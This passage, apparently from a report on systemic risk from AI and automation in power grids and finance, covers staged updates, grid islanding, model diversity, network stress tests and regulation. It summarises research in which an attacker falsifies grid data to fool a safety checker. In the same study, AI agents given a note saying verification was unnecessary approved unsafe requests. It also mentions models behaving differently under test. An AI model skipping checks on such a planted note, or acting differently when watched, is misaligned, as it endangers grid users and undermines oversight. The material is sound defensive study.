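Delays can also do harm when a device has to correct a problem. The regulations exempt a charger while it is providing a response service to the grid, which makes sense because a battery that waited eight minutes after the storm brought down the first power line would have been no help. In the equation for delayed corrections given earlier, a fleet whose delays are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of *T* stays stable while *K* × *T* is below π²/2, or about 4.9. With a ten-minute maximum, the combined gain *K* has to stay below 0.0082 per second.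 If every device waited exactly five minutes, the same average delay, the limit would be only 0.0052 per second. Spreading the delays is better than giving every device the same one, but a loop that needs fast correction works better with no added delay.

The British rule lets owners cancel the delay, and some companies have read this as permission to switch it off permanently, according to the government's consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025). If 30% of the 100,000 chargers started without the delay, they would still add 210 megawatts of demand at once. In December 2025 the government proposed to let owners cancel the delay only for one charging session at a time, and to extend random delays to smart heating and home batteries from the end of 2027. BEAMA, which represents manufacturers of electrical equipment, opposes the delays for home heating and wants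 them for cars only where simultaneous charging is a real danger to the local network.

The consultation also covers what happens after a power cut, when all the appliances in a district may restart together. Under the proposal, each appliance would restart at a random time unless a person had switched it on by hand. This would limit the surge from household AI agents described earlier. The proposal would begin as voluntary guidance and might become law from 2029.

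Companies that control many appliances remain a weak point because devices following their instructions do not have to add their own delay. A fault in a company's software could therefore still switch all the devices it controls at once. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* describes plans by Britain's energy regulator and government to license these companies, partly to protect grid stability.

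Randomness is most useful when it changes the timing of a sound decision, because random variation in the agents' opinions backfired in Kohli's wealth-management model.

### Staged software updates

With a staged update, a supplier sends the new version to a few devices, watches them, and sends it to the rest only if they keep working. A fault disables only the first group if it appears before the next stage begins. The CrowdStrike failure showed that every channel that can change a device's behaviour needs this protection, including those for data files, prompts and settings.

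The first group of devices in a staged rollout has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault affects one device in 200 because of an unusual combination of parts. A random group of 100 devices has a 39% chance of including at least one affected device, and a random group of 1,000 has a chance of over 99%. If the supplier instead chooses 1,000 devices in one office building, it may still miss the fault. A utility should also put its main system and its backup in different stages.

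Some faults pass every stage of a staged rollout because the event that triggers them has not happened yet. A forecaster that fails only in ice storms will appear to work during a month of summer testing. An AI model can also fail without crashing, so someone has to compare its outputs with the old version's as well as check that the computers are running.

Other faults appear only when many devices have the new version. If 1% of home batteries start charging at 3 a.m., the wholesale price hardly moves and the trial looks successful. In Hirth's simulations, price feedback mattered only once far more households had a battery. A battery supplier can therefore use the first stage of an update to check whether the software works, but it will need a simulation or much later stages to learn how the fleet affects the grid.

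Delay also creates risk when an update repairs a security weakness. Breeden warned that attackers can study a released repair to find the weakness it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. She cited the CrowdStrike failure as an example of the opposite danger, an update that itself causes disruption. If attackers need two days to work out the weakness, a week-long rollout leaves the final group exposed for five days. Urgent repairs can still be released in stages, but the stages need to be shorter. Even an hour's wait would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, since the affected computers crashed soon after they received the file.

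Breeden also asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly on empty machines. Either would help after a failed update, unlike a backup that automatically receives the same update.

### Splitting the grid

Staged updates limit how far a software fault spreads, and splitting a grid into parts does the same for an electrical disturbance. Relays usually make the split, for example when one region's generators fall out of step with another's. Operators can also plan the boundaries so that each part, called an island, has its own power stations, reserves and controls.

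During the Iberian blackout, the split from France left the rest of the European grid in service but did not solve the voltage problem in Spain and Portugal. In the 2003 North American blackout, however, a part of western New York with large hydroelectric stations kept running as an island, and engineers used it to help restart the areas around it.

An island keeps running only if it can quickly match generation to demand. Suppose a grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand splits into a northern and a southern half, each with 5,000. Power stations in the north are producing 6,000 megawatts and those in the south 4,000. Within seconds, the north has to reduce its output by 1,000 megawatts and the south has to disconnect customers who account for a fifth of its demand. A boundary that leaves both halves in balance avoids this, but the right boundary changes with the weather and the time of day.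 A forecasting tool could help choose it in advance.

Small islands are also more fragile. Losing a 1,000-megawatt power station removes a tenth of the supply in a 10,000-megawatt grid, but two-fifths in a 2,500-megawatt island. If the grid were permanently split into four such islands, each with a station of that size, it would need 4,000 megawatts of reserves instead of 1,000. This is the main argument for keeping the parts connected on ordinary days.

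Splitting a grid into islands can work electrically and still fail because of automated devices. A home battery in the southern half may keep charging because power is cheap in the national market, although its own island is short of electricity. As in the storm example, the price no longer reflects conditions on the local grid. A learned controller may never have been trained on islanded operation. If the island's controllers depend on a computer service in another region, the island isn't self-sufficient. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the outside data links during an exercise and checking whether devices switch to a safe local rule.

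### Running the network by hand

Operators can take over from an automated system that nobody trusts. This removes a shared software fault from the network, but people are slower and can handle fewer decisions. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve every action by every AI agent in finance. It is more achievable to keep people who can run a simpler service after a failure.

Human oversight takes a lot of staff. An operator may be on shift for about 32 of the 168 hours in a week, after allowing for holidays, illness and training, so staffing one post day and night takes five or six people. The workload also rises when the automation is most likely to fail. If each decision takes three minutes, one person can handle 20 an hour on a normal day, but a storm that requires 300 an hour would need 15 people. Waymo's remote workers in San Francisco fell behind because of a similar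 surge.

A cheaper approach is to reduce the number of decisions the operator has to make. With lighter loads, the ten power lines in the earlier example could survive two failures without any action between them. An operator who takes over from an optimiser may therefore need permission to run the grid less efficiently, by moving power to other lines or paying for more reserves. A utility that has used the optimiser to defer building new lines may be unable to do this.

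Operators also lose skills they don't practise. Swissgrid's operators chose control energy by hand until 2025, so people there should still know how, but later hires will learn the task only if someone arranges practice. A company could run one shift a month by hand while the AI system keeps producing recommendations that nobody acts on, then compare the results. Exercises should include wrong outputs as well as silent failures like the one in Ohio in 2003.

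Manual operation also needs independent sources of information, because trained staff can do little if their displays, telephones and maps all depend on the failed service. Breeden gave a more ambitious example from banking, in which one institution takes over another's basic functions during a disruption, and cited Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme. Utilities could lend each other staff in a similar way, but only if the staff know the other company's equipment and the same fault has not hit both.

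### What model diversity can achieve

Companies could also protect the network by using different AI models from one another. It is doubtful that they will, because the safest choice for one company may be riskier for all of them together.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this conflict among banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over several assets. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, the chance that many fail together can rise. A regulator who worries most about joint failures will therefore want banks to hold different mixes of assets.

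In a small example, two banks can invest in two assets, and each bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its money. In a given year, each asset independently has a 4% chance of losing a quarter of its value and a 1% chance of losing half.

| | Each bank buys a different asset | Both banks split their money equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 5% | 2.15% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 9.5% | 0% |
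| Chance that both fail | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Splitting the money protects a bank against a moderate loss in one asset, because it then loses only 12.5%. A severe loss in either asset, however, costs both banks 25%, and both fail. Splitting therefore makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a joint failure almost nine times as likely. In this example, specialised banks are better for society if a joint failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one.

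The same reasoning can apply to forecasting models instead of assets. If every utility averages forecasts from the same two suppliers, each will usually make smaller errors than with one supplier, but an extreme error by either supplier could affect them all. A rule requiring each utility to use at least two models could therefore make the utilities more alike. A rule meant to prevent joint failures would have to be based on the differences between utilities, measured, for example, by the share of a region's batteries that follow any one model.

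Using different models at different utilities helps only to the extent that the models fail at different times. Suppose two utilities each suffer a serious AI error on 5% of difficult days. If they use the same model, both fail on 5% of those days. If they use two independent models, both fail on only 0.25%. But if half of each model's failures come from a cause that affects both, the figure is about 2.6%, so adding the second model roughly halves the joint failures instead of cutting them by a factor of 20.

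Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that capable models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Buying from several suppliers still protects against faults at one supplier, such as an outage, a bad update or a stolen password, but it protects much less against gaps in shared training data or a false input that reaches every system. In Kohli's market simulation, varying the risk-check settings helped far more than adding model providers.

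Using several different models has drawbacks. Each additional model needs testing, security fixes and staff who understand it, and the second-best model may perform worse in everyday operation. A physical calculation or a simple fixed rule may be more useful than another language model because it is likely to fail for different reasons, but both systems can still fail for the same reason if they read the same false data.

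### Checking agents against separate evidence

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) proposes a way to deal with that last problem. It considers an AI agent that decides whether solar systems may send more power into a local grid. Too much power would push the voltage more than 5% above its normal level. In a common safety design, a separate program calculates the effect of the agent's decision before allowing it. But if the program and the agent use the same estimate of the grid, an error in that estimate will mislead both.

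Suppose the voltage is actually 4.5% above normal and the agent's request would raise it by another percentage point, to an unsafe 5.5%. An attacker has altered the data from the solar systems so that the estimate shows only 3.8%. The agent and a checker that uses the same estimate both predict 4.8%, so the request passes as safe. Xia's checker instead reads the voltage from customers' electricity meters, which report through a different channel. It adds the predicted rise to the meters' 4.5%, gets 5.5% and rejects the request.

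The checker predicts where the request will raise the voltage most and reads the meters there. It can also allow a quarter or half of the requested increase as a trial and compare the actual voltage rise with the prediction.

Xia tested this on a simulated grid with 26 solar systems, using 1,654 requests that were all deliberately close to the safe limit. The attacker controlled the solar data and knew how to avoid the usual tests for false measurements.

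| Method (Xia) | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional checker with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional checker with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar systems | 82% | 18% |
| Separate meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The check refused 22% of safe requests, but these refusals were concentrated next to the limit, and safe requests further from it would rarely fail. Refused requests also go to a human operator, who can review them.

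The meters helped much less when Xia added their readings to the other data. With each method set to refuse about 10% of safe requests, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests under attack, while the combined estimate approved 32%. The false data outweighed the four meters, so they corrected only about a sixth of the error. In the example above, the estimate would move from 3.8% to about 3.9%, and the checker would still approve the request. Independent evidence has to be able to override the shared data, because an attacker can outweigh it when the two are merely combined.

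The 3.1% figure applies only to an attacker who had not adapted to the checker. Xia then let the attacker adapt. The attacker made solar systems appear to be near full output already, which hid how much their output could rise, and 87% of unsafe requests passed. Xia fixed this by calculating the possible rise from the limits the operator had set instead of from the reported output, but an adapted attack still got 20% of unsafe requests through.

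Local grids have three separate conductors, or phases, and grid records sometimes show a solar system on the wrong one. In these cases, the new checker approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the conventional checker. The meters could not fully correct the error because the information about each meter's phase came from the same records.

Xia also tested three Claude models from Anthropic in the agent's role, expecting them to be deceived like the conventional checker, but they did better. Without any enforced check, the models usually read the meters anyway, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack caused a violation. But when the input included a note that verification wasn't required, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The enforced checker stopped all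 three requests.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the checker as a tool, and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making its approval compulsory did not reduce violations, almost all of which came from requests that the checker had wrongly passed. Once agents use a checker reliably, improving it matters more than requiring its use. Enforcement is still a sensible precaution, because future models may not call the checker as reliably.

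The experiment covered one small grid and one family of models, and the attacker could not alter the meters. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes in practice, so the method suits decisions about how much solar power to admit but is far too slow for a relay.

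## Testing and regulating whole networks

A checker that evaluates one request at a time can approve several requests that are safe separately but not together. Suppose the voltage in a local grid is 4.5% above normal, the limit is 5%, and three AI agents simultaneously request to send in more solar power. Each request would raise the voltage by 0.2 percentage points. The checker predicts 4.7% for each request and approves all three, which pushes the voltage to 5.1%.

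### Why separate tests miss group failures

Anyone who tests a single system has to assume something about the rest of the network, and the easiest assumption is that nothing else changes. Suppose ten AI agents each manage a bond fund. A regulator shows each agent bad news that has lowered a bond's price by 2% and passes the agent if its own sales lower the price by at most another 0.5%. Each agent sells $10 million of the bond, which lowers the price by 0.3%, so all ten pass. But if all ten receive the news on the same morning, their combined sales lower the price by 3%.

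More detailed documents about each agent might not reveal this. Kolt and colleagues quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1962 that in a complex system it is hard to infer how the whole will behave even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Testers therefore have to run the agents together to see how they behave as a group.

Infrastructure operators can seldom do this on the real network. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators have to keep old equipment running continuously, get little time for tests and can't see inside their vendors' models, whereas researchers often assume they can test transparent models offline. A simulation avoids some of these problems, because the tester needs only each model's outputs and can let the simulated network fail.

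### A network test, step by step

The tester first chooses which systems to test together. In the bond example, one group could be ten copies of an agent that sells once the price has fallen by 2%. Another could have five of these agents and five that sell only after a fall of 4%. A realistic group would also include the people and fixed-rule programs that trade the same bond. The tester should run one group without any AI to see what the AI changes.

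Next, every agent receives the same shock, in this example the news that lowers the price by 2%. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so the news should look like ordinary data.

The agents' actions then have to change the environment. If the tester held the price at 2% below its starting point, five agents in the mixed group would sell and the other five would never react. In a real market, the first five sales would lower the price further, and the other five would respond.

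Finally, the tester measures correlation, recovery time and total loss. A single run is not enough to calculate a correlation, so the tester repeats the simulation with shocks of different sizes and records which agents sell in each round. To calculate recovery time, the tester assumes that buyers raise the price by half a percentage point an hour once selling stops. The total loss is the amount sellers gave up by selling below the original price.

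| Effect of each $10 million sale | Group | Total fall in price | Recovery time | Sellers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Ten identical agents | 5% | 10 hours | $3.5 million |
| 0.3% | Five of each kind | 3.5% | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 0.5% | Ten identical agents | 7% | 14 hours | $4.5 million |
| 0.5% | Five of each kind | 7% | 14 hours | $4.5 million |

Mixing the agents cuts the loss by about 60% when each sale lowers the price by 0.3%, but doesn't reduce it at 0.5%, because the first five sales then push the price past the point where the other five agents sell. The result changes at 0.4%. Two careful testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agents by making slightly different assumptions about the buyers. Testers should report results for a range of assumptions and identify where the conclusion changes.

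### Checking a simulation against past events

A tester can estimate the effect of each sale from ordinary trading days, then replay a past crisis without adjusting the simulation further. A match with the crisis proves little if the tester adjusted the simulation to produce it.

Matching the size of a past fall isn't enough either. In the bottom half of the table, both groups cause a 7% fall, but the identical agents sell in one wave and the mixed agents in two. To tell which group better describes the real market, the tester has to compare the timing of the sales, and preferably who sold.

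A good simulation should also avoid predicting disruption that did not happen. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, but that spillovers to other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. If a simulation of European bond markets reproduced the rise in French yields but also predicted turmoil in Britain, its links between the two markets would be too strong.

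A simulation may need to be based on more than one past event. A model of Virginia's data centres with only the rule about three voltage dips would have reproduced the 2024 disconnection, but would probably have missed the one in 2026, which unfolded differently.

Past events also involved few AI agents or none, so a replay mostly checks the simulated market or grid. The tester has to check the agents separately, for example by giving them data from a recent working day and comparing their choices with what they actually did that day.

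### What authorities are testing

Central banks already use agent-based models, simulations in which each participant follows its own decision rule. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* surveys this work. The official project closest to the test described above is Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

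BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to let language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The project's partners want to know how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a poster for the project, the partners will also examine whether the agents amplify stress, and they will try out interventions. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report, and BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

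The comparison with fixed-rule managers is valuable because the simulated market, rather than the language models trading in it, might cause correlated trades. BIS's short descriptions do not specify how trades will move prices, and in the bond example that assumption determined whether a remedy worked.

The Bank of England's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms would cope with sophisticated attacks and the disruption that follows. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once. Neither exercise covers trading agents that behave alike.

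The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario is closer to a network test. Breeden says such exercises have several rounds, which show how firms behave as they learn of one another's actions. The current exercise covers private markets, and its imagined recession includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Turmoil caused by AI is an option for the next, but officials had not decided by October 2026, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

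If the Bank chooses that option, it will have to decide who answers on behalf of firms' AI agents. A manager can say how the firm would respond to a falling market, but may not know what the firm's agent would do in the third round. The firm could run the agent on each round's data and submit the agent's decision instead of a manager's guess.

Electricity planners have tested whole networks for much longer. The N-1 rule requires them to simulate the grid after the loss of any single component, and because the laws of power flow are known, the grid is less uncertain than a market. The behaviour of devices is harder to include in the simulation. NERC noted after the 2024 event in Virginia that planners had not prepared for such a large loss of demand, so even a well-established test can leave out an event that later happens. Every two years NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities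 practise responding to simulated attacks, but it mainly tests how people work together.

California's requirement that emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds applies to each robotaxi company separately. A company could meet it and still have cars that block another company's cars after a power cut.

### Data for detecting correlation

A firm can monitor its own AI agent perfectly and still not know that it behaves like other firms' agents. For example, suppose two markets each have 100 agents, each at a different fund. In the first market, each agent sells on 10% of days, independently of the others. In the second, one day in ten is stressful, and each agent has a 55% chance of selling on a stressful day and a 5% chance on any other day, so each agent still sells on an average of 10% of days.

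In the first market, about ten agents sell on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never do. In the second, about 55 sell on every stressful day. In both markets, each fund's own records show an agent that sells on one day in ten.

A theoretical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, the extra risk of extreme losses comes from agents changing their behaviour together, not from how often they act on average. This risk is the same whether or not the agents were right to follow one another, so a supervisor can act without settling that question.

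Someone with the trading records of all 100 funds could see the pattern, but only if the records included days that were not calm. In the second market, the correlation between any two agents is 0.25 over all days but zero over calm days alone. A supervisor who sampled only a calm month would wrongly conclude that the agents were independent.

To find out why agents act together, a supervisor also needs to know what they have in common. This requires a record of each agent's model and version, supplier, data feeds, risk settings and update times. Thapa and colleagues recommend an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of the components an AI system depends on. With such records, a supervisor could check whether funds that use the same model trade more alike than funds that merely hold similar bonds.

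Existing records provide only some of the information needed to detect when firms using the same AI model trade alike. EU rules require trading firms to report a code for the algorithm behind each trade, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two funds that use the same language model would report different codes. An AI supplier might notice that thousands of customers are asking about the same bond, but it can't see whether they then sell. Someone has to combine the trading records with the suppliers' records, and competing firms have good reasons not to show theirs to each other.

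Many firms may also be unable to describe their own systems fully. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports on a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in Britain. Of these firms, 75% used AI, and nearly half of those using it only partly understood it. Outside suppliers provided the AI in a third of use cases.

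The same authorities asked about AI agents in a survey published in October 2026, which Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms regardless of size, so the effect on markets is hard to judge from them, and the 2% could be a few start-ups or a few of the largest traders.

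### What the rules cover

Most of the rules that now apply to AI in infrastructure deal with one system, one firm or one supplier.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Single system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force | Single model |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | In force | Financial firms and their technology suppliers |
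| UK critical third parties regime | In force, with first designations expected in 2026 | Supplier |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | In force | Single firm, plus trading halts for whole markets |
| US guidance on AI in infrastructure | Voluntary | Single system or operator |
| N-1 rule for electricity grids | In force | Network |

The AI Act's infrastructure category covers AI systems used as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. A program that charges home batteries to save money is probably not a safety component, so the category would not cover it, even if a million copies together could disturb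 the grid.

Whether a model falls into the act's separate "systemic risk" category depends mainly on how capable it is, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and his co-authors object that this could miss smaller AI systems that infrastructure depends on heavily, while including large models that little depends on.

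Hacker and colleagues consider the EU's Digital Services Act better at identifying systemic risk. That law places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it measures reach instead of computing power. For a grid, a similar measure would be how many megawatts one controller manages.

Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which they say largely ignores how unpredictably failures cascade. This is slightly unfair, because the definition also mentions risks that spread along the value chain, as Hacker and colleagues note. However, a value chain runs from a model to the products built on it, so it does not include two unrelated trading agents that react to the same falling price.

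The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European authorities directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical suppliers to finance. Britain's critical third parties regime gives its regulators similar powers. The British regime aims to manage risks from a failure or disruption of a supplier's services, according to Breeden's (2026) letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. That aim would cover an AI supplier's outage, but perhaps not a model that gives a thousand funds the same advice, because no service would have failed.

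The Treasury had not designated any suppliers under the British regime when Breeden wrote on 1 April 2026, more than a year after regulators published the final rules. It was still gathering evidence. A minister said the Treasury expected to make the first decisions that year, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to test their algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on the subject in February 2026, but such briefings guide supervisors and do not create new duties. Trading halts protect a whole market, but only after prices have moved a long way. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. The areas that Business Quarter lists (management oversight, model governance,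 testing and incident management) are mostly matters for individual firms.

American guidance is mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Kolt and colleagues describe it as non-binding. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published principles for using AI in the systems that control physical equipment. The principles advise operators to maintain human oversight and plan for safe failure. Utilities must still meet reliability standards that apply whether or not they use AI.

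### Whether existing rules are enough

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee noted that the Bank and the FCA ran no AI-specific stress tests of cyber defences or markets. It wanted the FCA to give clearer guidance on how existing rules apply, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers, both by the end of the year.

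In her letter, Breeden rejects the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She defends rules that do not depend on the technology, such as the Bank's 2023 principles for how banks manage model risk. Many respondents to an earlier consultation saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, and the industry welcomed the Bank's approach. Neither point is strong evidence that the rules protect the network, because firms would bear the cost of stricter rules and, as the example of the 100 funds shows, may not see the danger. Her argument that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system is stronger. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered such use limited in November.

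Past network failures also support technology-neutral rules. The Flash Crash and the disconnection of data centres in Virginia both involved fixed-rule automation, so a law that applied only to AI would not have covered them. A limit on how much demand may disconnect after one disturbance would apply equally to a fixed rule, a learned controller and an AI agent.

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should act early, because by the time they fully understand how a technology affects a complex system, it may be too late to prevent harm. Closing borders similarly works best before a disease has spread. But unlike an infection, AI can have benefits. In some simulations, AI traders kept prices closer to fair value, so restricting them early could make markets less stable.

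Collecting data early carries much less risk, and supervisors can't easily make up for a late start. If they wait until after a crash to record which models firms use, they may never find out which agents took part in it. The reporting has to be specific to AI, or supervisors won't learn that 40 funds use the same model.

Breeden left more room for new rules in her June speech, saying that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough. The Bank has since answered part of the committee's criticism by adding AI threats to its 2027 cyber test, but it has not yet committed to a market-wide test of AI agents.

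Regulators can make a network safer by changing the rules for its parts. Germany protected its grid by changing a requirement for individual solar inverters, after engineers had worked out what would happen if the inverters all switched off together. The AI Act could be used in the same way, because EU authorities can amend parts of it, including its list of high-risk uses. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead the authorities to add a use to that list. A network test could provide such information, for example by showing that copies of one battery controller would remove 2,000 megawatts from the grid within a second.
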